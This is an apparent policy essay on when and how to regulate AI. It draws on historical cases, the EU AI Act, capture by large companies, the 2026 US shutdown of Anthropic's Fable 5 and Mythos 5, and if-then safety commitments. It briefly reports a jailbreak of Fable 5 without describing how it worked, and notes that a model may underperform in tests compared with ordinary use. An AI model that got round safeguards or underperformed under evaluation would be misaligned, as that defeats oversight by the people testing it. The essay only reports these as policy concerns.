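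Scholars disagree about how much of the delay comes from NEPA itself. In 2022, John Ruple, Jamie Pleune and Erik Heiny examined more than 41,000 US Forest Service decisions and attributed many delays to small budgets, staff turnover, slow applicants and other laws. If they are right, loosening NEPA without hiring more staff would save less time than the law's critics expect. In 2023, when the law was 53 years old, Congress limited most full studies to two years and 150 pages.

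AI rules could go out of date much faster. Ball expects this to happen to laws that cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53. Better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold within a year or two. Reasoning models also gain ability by doing more computation while they answer, which a training threshold doesn't include. A legislature could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover many harmless models from small companies.

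### Growing stricter: nuclear licensing

Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, described "regulatory ratcheting" in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He calculated that new requirements over the 1970s raised the steel needed for a plant of the same output by 41 percent and the piping by 50 percent. Regulators often changed the rules during construction, and builders had to redo finished work. Each change had a safety reason, but nobody had to show that the changes together were worth the cost.

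Other researchers attribute less of the rise in nuclear construction costs to regulation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT (2020) found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72 percent of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules caused some of this, but so did poor management and falling productivity on building sites. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus reported in 2016 that costs fell in South Korea, where builders repeated standard designs, while they rose in the United States. Regulation alone therefore doesn't make nuclear plants unaffordable, though rules that change during construction probably add a lot to their cost.

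In 1985, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limited its ability to keep adding requirements for existing plants. From then on, it generally had to show that a new requirement would make a plant substantially safer and was worth the cost.

Export controls on AI chips showed a similar tendency. The United States introduced them in 2022, tightened them in 2023, and in January 2025 issued a rule that sorted most countries into tiers. Ball (2025) called this a case study in how regulation grows, "like a plant or a weed". But the Trump administration dropped the January rule four months later. An administration can withdraw its predecessor's rule fairly easily, particularly when large companies want it gone, whereas repealing a law requires another vote in Congress.

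### Weak agencies: research ethics boards

In 1972 the American press revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis for decades to study the disease. Congress responded with a 1974 law that led research institutions to set up ethics boards, which review research on people before it starts. The boards are usually local committees, and most of their members have other jobs.

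Lee Green and colleagues showed in 2006 how differently research ethics boards can interpret the same rules. They submitted one observational study to the boards at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs sites. One board exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months seeking approval.

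The federal office that supervises the boards could be just as rigid. More than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, had adopted a simple checklist for inserting catheters. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that infections there fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The next year, the office objected that the hospitals were doing research without full ethical approval. The project stopped collecting data until the office changed its mind in early 2008.

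It's hard to say whether research ethics boards do more good than harm, because the abuses they prevent leave no record. The bioethicist Christine Grady pointed out in 2010 that there was little evidence on how well they protect people. Federal rules have since exempted more low-risk research and now require most federally funded studies run at several American sites to use a single board.

Staffing is a more basic weakness of the agencies that would supervise AI. According to Ball's essay from June, CAISI's new head lost his job within days, and its staff were reportedly under orders to stop work during much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos models. Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience at a frontier AI company. Early legislation wouldn't fix this by itself, because a government has to hire the staff before it can apply detailed rules competently.

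### Ozone, aviation and Three Mile Island

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest case of an early rule that worked. Governments agreed to halve production of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, but scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. As the evidence grew stronger, governments replaced the cut with a full phase-out in 1990, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries from 2000 to 1996. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) estimated that without controls the world would have lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065.

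As Berger and Oehlsen note, no company or country had a reason to give up CFCs on its own. Competing AI companies are in a similar position. CFCs were otherwise an easier problem. A few chemical companies made them, substitutes could be developed, and scientists could measure both the chemicals and the damage. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international controls partly because it expected to sell the substitutes.

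Aviation shows that an industry can welcome early rules. American airlines and manufacturers wanted the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought the public wouldn't fly without federal safety standards. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death on a passenger flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better jet engines, radar and flight simulators contributed to this, but regulators also made it easier to learn from mistakes. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA with some protection from punishment.

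A good regulatory system can still decline. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after the US regulator had left much of the safety certification to Boeing.

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut off cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that a similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and that engineers' warnings about it had never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. It also criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already regulated the industry heavily, for concentrating on large equipment failures and neglecting smaller ones and human error. The presidential commission thought safety rules could become so long and complicated that they made plants less safe.

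Berger and Oehlsen argue that poor safety held nuclear power back by provoking a public backlash, and that careless AI developers could do the same to AI. Dozens of reactors already under construction opened after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, so Berger and Oehlsen are wrong to say that no new plant came online for 30 years. New projects did stall, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't authorize another new reactor until 2012. But the industry was in trouble before the accident. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey argued in 2013 that rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity had started the decline. The accident probably deepened and prolonged it.

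### Why some rules worked better

Timing doesn't seem to explain why some of these rules went wrong. Congress acted on drugs, pollution and research ethics after the harm was visible, and those laws still developed the faults that Ball fears. Governments agreed to a treaty limiting CFCs before the science was settled, and it worked well. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that laws are hard to change than that early laws are worse than late ones. They also weaken the case for reactive government, which Ball prefers, since a law passed after a scandal can be badly targeted too.

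The successful rules had better feedback. Scientists could measure ozone, and a crash gives investigators a definite event to explain. An ethics board almost never finds out what a delayed study would have discovered. Aviation companies also lose money from both crashes and needless groundings, so they have reason to complain when rules are too weak or too strict. Few people have a similar reason to complain when a regulator delays a drug they have never heard of.

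Governments corrected the four troubled systems, but slowly. Faster drug reviews came after 30 years, broader exemptions for low-risk research after about 45, and firm time limits on environmental studies after 53. The NRC restrained its own demands after only about a decade. The parties to the Montreal Protocol strengthened their treaty within three years. They could do so because expert panels regularly reviewed the science and the treaty let members tighten its limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new agreement each time.

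Seven cases chosen because they are famous can't establish a general law, and none of them closely matches AI. Cyberattacks and fraud, like crashes, happen often enough to study. Loss of control has no long record of accidents, and regulators can't measure it reliably, as they could with ozone. They would therefore have poor feedback on any rule against it, and the older rules did worst when feedback was poor.

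### The EU AI Act

The European Union is running the largest test of early AI law. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use. It banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit decisions. This works for software with one use, but a general-purpose model can screen job applicants and also write malware, so it has no single use to classify.

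Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The chapter's strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The negotiators corrected the original target with the kind of threshold that Ball expects to go out of date, although the Commission can change the number without a new law.

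The added chapter requires developers of these models to report serious incidents, but the duty depends on how one reads a single definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two cases from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and has not said whether it told the EU about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

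In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records that they took effect on 27 July 2026. The main high-risk duties would have begun six days later.

| Part of the AI Act | Original starting date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
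| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties to tell people about AI use and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Still generally 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems used on their own, as in hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Two new bans, on AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |

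Critics can treat the delay as proof that the law came too early. The high-risk duties rely on technical standards that were not ready, so the EU had to postpone the duties before they applied. Companies that had prepared for the original date spent money sooner than they needed to. The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus delayed the duties without fixing either problem.

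Defenders of the Act can answer that the EU noticed a problem and changed the law. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, whereas the Omnibus took about eight months. The Omnibus also added protections, including a ban on intimate images that responds to a harm generative AI had made much more common since 2021. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* implies this when it describes the changes as a new balance between innovation and public protection. The National Law Review warns businesses not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause.

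Both readings fit what has happened so far, partly because postponement is the easiest kind of amendment. Companies that haven't yet paid to comply welcome it, and nobody loses an existing protection. Removing a duty is harder once companies have spent money on it and officials have built careers enforcing it. The EU hasn't tried that yet. Its amendments rolled back nothing that was already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. That could mean the earlier provisions work well enough to keep, or that lock-in has begun.

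The delay applies to the part of the Act that lawmakers designed before general-purpose models became dominant, while the chapter they added later kept its original dates. This gives some support to Ball's view that it helps to know what form a technology will take before regulating it. It also suggests that a flawed early law can give legislators something to build on, since they added the rules for general-purpose models to a bill already under negotiation. It is too early to judge the high-risk rules themselves, because no company has to comply with them before December 2027.

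## How AI rules can entrench companies and governments

A rule can achieve its purpose, stay up to date and still do harm by changing who holds power. It can favor large companies, which find it easier to comply and then gain influence over later rules. It can also give power to the officials who apply it, if companies need their permission to release a product. Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse.

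### How compliance costs favor large companies

Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule doesn't depend on how much a company sells. A developer that has to test its models for dangerous abilities needs specialists, secure computers, lawyers and an outside auditor, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs $20 million a year and that every company's profit before this expense is 20 percent of its revenue. Compliance would then take all the profit of a company with $100 million in revenue, but only 1 percent of the profit of a company with $10 billion.

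| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 billion | $100 million |
| Compliance cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.04% | 20% |
| Profit before the rule | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Profit after the rule | $9.98 billion | Nothing |

If the small developer closes and its customers move to the large one, the large company earns 20 percent on an extra $100 million of sales, or $20 million, which is enough to cover its own compliance costs. If two such rivals close, the large company earns more from their customers than it spends on compliance.

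Large companies then have a reason to defend the rule and the means to shape the next one. They employ people who understand the technology, and a regulator short of expertise will ask those people what is practical. They will tend to recommend what their companies already do. Each new requirement then costs the large companies little, while a newcomer with a different method has to copy theirs or argue for an exception. A licensing requirement strengthens the effect, because a newcomer can't operate without a license. An article from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that licensing AI could create "a competitive moat that protects incumbents".

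American aviation shows how far regulation can entrench existing companies. The federal safety rules worked well, but from 1938 the government also decided which airlines could fly which routes, a job soon taken over by the Civil Aeronautics Board. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic service and approved none. Congress opened the market in 1978. Part of the board's job was to protect the industry's finances. A safety regulator can avoid that role by never considering whether the market needs another company.

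### Evidence from privacy law and AI policy

The closest recent evidence on digital companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of suppliers for EU visitors by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new apps.

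Large technology companies lobbied to weaken the GDPR, but they can gain even from a rule they didn't want. This makes it hard to identify regulatory capture from a rule's results alone.

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence through academic research. The experts' main worry was that companies would get weak rules or none. They worried less that companies would get strict rules to keep out rivals. These are the impressions of a small group, but OpenAI's record fits them. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. In June 2026, when licensing was a real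 possibility, OpenAI published a policy blueprint in which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not "approve or block deployments", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If OpenAI had expected licenses to protect it, it would probably have asked for them again.

### Exempting small companies

The usual remedy is to exempt companies below a certain size. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This protects startups, but it moves the problem to companies just above the threshold. In the example above, a company that grows past $500 million owes $20 million, and it has to reach $600 million before its profit recovers. Until then, it would do better to stop growing or sell to a larger company.

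Companies respond to rules that depend on their size. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) studied France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees, and found that unusually many firms stop at 49. In the United States, Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic found that the share of wages spent on compliance work is highest in workplaces of about 500 people. Exemptions may protect the smallest employers, while the largest can spread the cost over more staff.

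Lawmakers who exempt small companies also assume that those companies build less dangerous models. That is usually true at the frontier, because training costs so much, but a small developer can copy much of a leading model's ability by training on that model's answers. A threshold based on capability would cover such a developer, which would then have to pay the full cost of compliance. An exemption also doesn't reduce the influence of the companies that remain covered. If a law applies to five companies, the regulator will get most of its information from them.

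### How control over releases becomes power

A government that can delay a model's release has power over the company developing it, even without owning the company. A frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and its developer earns much of that back in the few months before competitors catch up, as Dean Ball points out in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). If a model would lead the market for four months, a one-month delay takes away a quarter of that time. The power to choose which company waits is especially valuable, because delaying a single company lets its rivals take its customers, while delaying every company hurts each one less.

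Officials with the power to approve AI models can ask for things that no law requires, and a company that will need approval for its next model has good reason to agree quietly. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that the first concessions might serve the public but later ones could restrict speech. It compares this with China, where the government can veto AI products and their output.

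The left-leaning Center for American Progress is just as worried. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Adam Conner wrote for the center, describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, an administration secretly gives its own party early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other party. In the second, a president blocks one company's model and approves one from a competitor in which his family has invested.

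Courts might limit control over model outputs. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. There is a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to decide quickly and justify any ban in court.

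### The American release controls of 2026

In the spring of 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to a Wall Street Journal story discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials worried that the wrong people would get access to the model's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. The government was influencing who else could buy a product it wanted for itself, though no law gave it the authority to make Anthropic comply.

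On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which companies could let the government use a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which is responsible for electronic spying, decides which models the framework covers, based on a classified test of hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval.

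Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later. It offered Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, only to trusted organizations, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from foreigners, so it shut off both models for everyone. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

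Two weeks later, Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). On the same day, 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners instead of the public. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested the limited release and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

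Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. The government thus used a 19-day shutdown to gain a role in Anthropic's later releases, even though the June order was supposed to make that role voluntary.

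### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Semafor reported that officials showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, as summarized in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organizations asked for its release in a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signers ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret but feared that showing the rules only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture.

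The letter offers no evidence that capture has happened, but the mechanism is plausible because a developer can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies equally.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents, and in September the government gave it 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed by these records. A month later, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In early November the White House's cyber office refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's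 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Security or retaliation

The government was mainly concerned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reportedly found for Fable 5. Officials believed it could give unapproved users access to the model's hacking abilities. One official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that Fable had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The administration also feared misuse by Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

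Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and the company argued that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. The law firm Steptoe describes a slightly more serious result, in which the model once showed how someone could exploit a flaw. The episode did lead Anthropic to add a filter against jailbreaks, which Commerce's own AI lab tested before Fable returned.

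Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February, and the administration was fighting in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". Ball could not tell whether the shutdown was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme concern for security. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

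The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the security worries were real, because OpenAI had no such dispute and had recently signed a contract with the Defense Department. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order that took away a product people were already using. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how much of this difference in treatment came from risk, timing or politics.

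### Whether a law would have prevented the improvisation

Ball opposed the June order from the day Trump signed it because he thought it prepared the way for licensing. He called the secrecy around it "egregious". When the government restricted GPT-5.6 later that month, he argued in *What Should Be Done* that events had proved him right. He also saw a threat to investment. Companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and they would not spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred customers chosen by the government.

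Others blame the improvisation on the lack of a law. Transformer argued in the spring that legislators had failed to act in time, despite years of warnings from researchers that AI models would come to matter for national security. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

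An article in Just Security, an online law journal, noted that the administration could not lawfully require licenses unless Congress passed a new statute or the administration invoked an existing one, which the June order did not do. The article predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt without plausible statutory backing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued a directive under existing export control law, and Anthropic obeyed it at once.

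This suggests that without an AI law, officials can still intervene in AI by using laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. But a new law wouldn't remove those older powers by itself, so the Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto for any restriction on a model, whichever law officials use. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order's framework was a good start and should have been mandatory. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Opponents of licensing can correctly answer that, even with better safeguards, a statute would make this power permanent and easier to use.

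### Power in an unregulated company

Leaving companies alone could concentrate power too. Fist and Khan point out that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If AI made research ten times as fast, two months of exclusive use would bring as much progress as 20 months do today. The company might then have a large advantage in hacking or persuasion over everyone else, including the government.

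Fist and Khan consider this speculative for AI, but they cite companies that misused much smaller advantages. The United Fruit Company lobbied successfully for a military coup in Guatemala, and Purdue Pharma misled regulators and the public to sell more opioids. Both acted in countries with governments and laws, so the examples support the need for effective oversight more than for any particular rule.

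The 2026 controls did little about this danger because they applied to releases. When Trump signed the June order, the policy analyst Dave Kasten noted that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. Delaying a release can even widen the gap, since the developer and its chosen partners can use a model that the public can't. The NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers, was reportedly using Mythos for offensive hacking by early June.

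Government and company power could also grow together. Officials have discussed taking shares in AI companies, and OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5 percent stake as part of a plan in which other developers would do the same, according to the Center for AI Safety. Equal stakes would give officials less reason to favor one large developer over another, but would also give them a financial reason to protect all of these developers from newcomers and free open-weight models.

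### Which rules officials can abuse most easily

A week after the July letter, forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes several ways to slow American AI development and compares how easily a hostile government could misuse them. They argue that a limit on the share of compute that companies spend on new models is hard to turn against one company, because it applies equally to all of them. Officials could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators could check the company's records against a fixed limit. Bias in a risk assessment is much harder to prove, because the assessment depends on the assessor's judgment.

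The same test can be applied to other rules, including the controls of 2026.

| Rule | What officials or assessors decide | Room for abuse |
|---|---|---|
| The same compute limit for every frontier developer | The limit, and whether a company has exceeded it | Small, once the limit is public |
| A ban on using recent models for AI research | Which tasks count as AI research | Moderate |
| A capability limit | Which tests to use and how to read the results | Moderate if the tests are public, large if they are secret |
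| A maximum level of risk | How dangerous a company's work is | Large |
| Case-by-case approval with no published standard | Who may release a model, when, and to whom | Very large |

The AI Futures Project still thinks a cap on risk would be the best rule if a government could apply it well. Unlike a uniform compute limit, it would reward companies for choosing safer designs and let them move faster when their work is safe. To reduce bias, the group would average estimates from several outside assessors and give each assessor the same weight for every company. It acknowledges that AI companies would press the assessors for favorable results, so the rule is open to capture by companies as well as abuse by officials.

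A uniform limit leaves officials the least discretion, but it can also strengthen large companies that are already ahead. One of the project's proposals would require frontier developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily meet this requirement, but a research company with no product would have to find customers before it could train a frontier model.

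### Objections to the July letter

Some critics of *Pacing the Frontier* accept that AI may be dangerous but are more afraid of whoever would control a slowdown. Luke Drago, for example, complains that slowdown proposals concentrate control. Other opponents go further and see any groundwork for an agreement as a step toward tyranny.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, made a fuller version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), three years before the letter. He argued that licensing and monitoring AI development would leave only a few organizations in control of the strongest models. Everyone else would lose the means to study those models or defend themselves, and people who wanted power would try to take over those organizations. He preferred to keep AI development open so that many people could work on defenses. Open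 development is a reasonable answer to hacking but a much weaker one to engineered viruses, because defenders have no quick remedy for them.

Critics can also point out that most signers work for companies that already lead the field, and that slowing frontier development could preserve that lead. The effect depends on the rule. A limit that applies only above a high level of capability holds back the leaders first and lets smaller companies catch up, although it also stops them from overtaking the leaders. A license that only the leaders can afford would protect them much more.

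Supporters of the letter can answer the fear of tyranny by pointing out that the US government shut down two models in June, before anyone had built tools for pacing. Officials who lack a precise and lawful tool may use a crude one. But pacing tools would reach further than the June directive, because they would have to monitor research inside companies and, under an international agreement, in other countries. The letter does not settle who would control these tools.

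## Rules that leave room to change course

Governments could regulate AI early with less risk if bad rules were easy to correct, and could wait more safely if they were able to act quickly once a danger became clear. Under some proposals, governments would learn about AI and hire staff now, then write heavy rules later. Under others, lawmakers would pass a rule now that takes effect only if AI reaches a certain level of ability, or that expires unless they renew it.

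### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) make the fullest case for preparing first. They start from four assumptions. AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what form it will take. Governments will eventually have to oversee a technology with such large military uses. Building a competent overseer takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to regulate well later.

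The strategy is "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. They think governments should accept almost any financial cost, even for a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. The only downside that worries them is lost innovation.

Most of the proposed measures would give the government information. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive results to a federal office. Auditors would check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. A new law would protect employees who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. The government would also test models, help companies guard against theft, and hire more experts than it currently needs, with a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies. An agency would define which models the rules covered, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature.

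The burden on companies could be small. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but didn't oppose the basic idea. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to show why they distrust detailed early rules. The act regulated home taping, and personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately.

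This strategy's main weakness is that an agency can spot a danger and still lack the legal power to stop it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it might not grant that power in time. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may not be enough if serious dangers appear when transformative AI is close. But they deliberately left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them to punish its opponents.

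Anthropic's models were shut down less than eight weeks after the essay appeared. Officials had the legal power to act but few experts to judge the problem, which supports building capacity first. Export controls would be less useful against an unreleased model that a company uses in its own research.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to add a particular safeguard if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued for such commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. These commitments, like the thresholds that Fist and Khan propose, can appeal even to people who expect no danger.

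Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 10 percent of novices can complete a set of virology laboratory tasks using only the internet. A developer promises that if more than 30 percent can do so with its new model, it will not release the model until it has added filters for dangerous biology questions and better protection against theft. It then recruits 40 novices to test the model. If 13 or more succeed, the developer must add the safeguards before release. Otherwise, it can release the model as planned.

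Now suppose the model's true success rate is 34 percent, above the threshold. In a trial of 40 people, chance alone would keep the count at 12 or below more than a third of the time, and the developer would release a dangerous model without the safeguards. With 400 people, this would happen about one time in 20. But a larger trial doesn't help if the volunteers use the model badly, or if the model performs worse in tests than in ordinary use.

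Real tests have been hard to interpret. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that, as of mid-2025, researchers had not measured a significant effect of AI on novices' ability to make biological weapons. Since then, models have kept improving on every biology benchmark.

The company can also change the threshold. If 14 of the 40 novices (35 percent) succeed and the company raises the threshold from 30 to 40 percent, it can release the same model without the safeguards, although the danger is the same. Companies sometimes have good reasons to move a threshold, since the first ones were largely guesses. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved its threshold because it had learned something or because it was about to miss its own target.

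In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a biological weapons threshold. Acting without proof was sensible because the tests were uncertain. But Anthropic had followed bad practice about a week earlier by narrowing the matching security standard so that it no longer covered some employees who might steal the model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized the company for weakening the standard just before it had to meet it.

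The largest developers all have frameworks of this kind, but with exceptions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model rated "High" and while it develops one rated "Critical". OpenAI may relax these requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, manipulation and loss of control.

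Anthropic's original policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on risk. It now says it would delay development if it believed that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

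The exceptions at OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on what competitors do, as the economic models of racing would predict. A law that applied the same threshold to every developer would remove this excuse, at least within one country. It would also make a badly chosen threshold harder to correct.

### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish safety plans and follow them. New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it closer to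 SB 53.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above both SB 53 thresholds |
| Main duties | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire a yearly auditor | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, under a new state oversight office |
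| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

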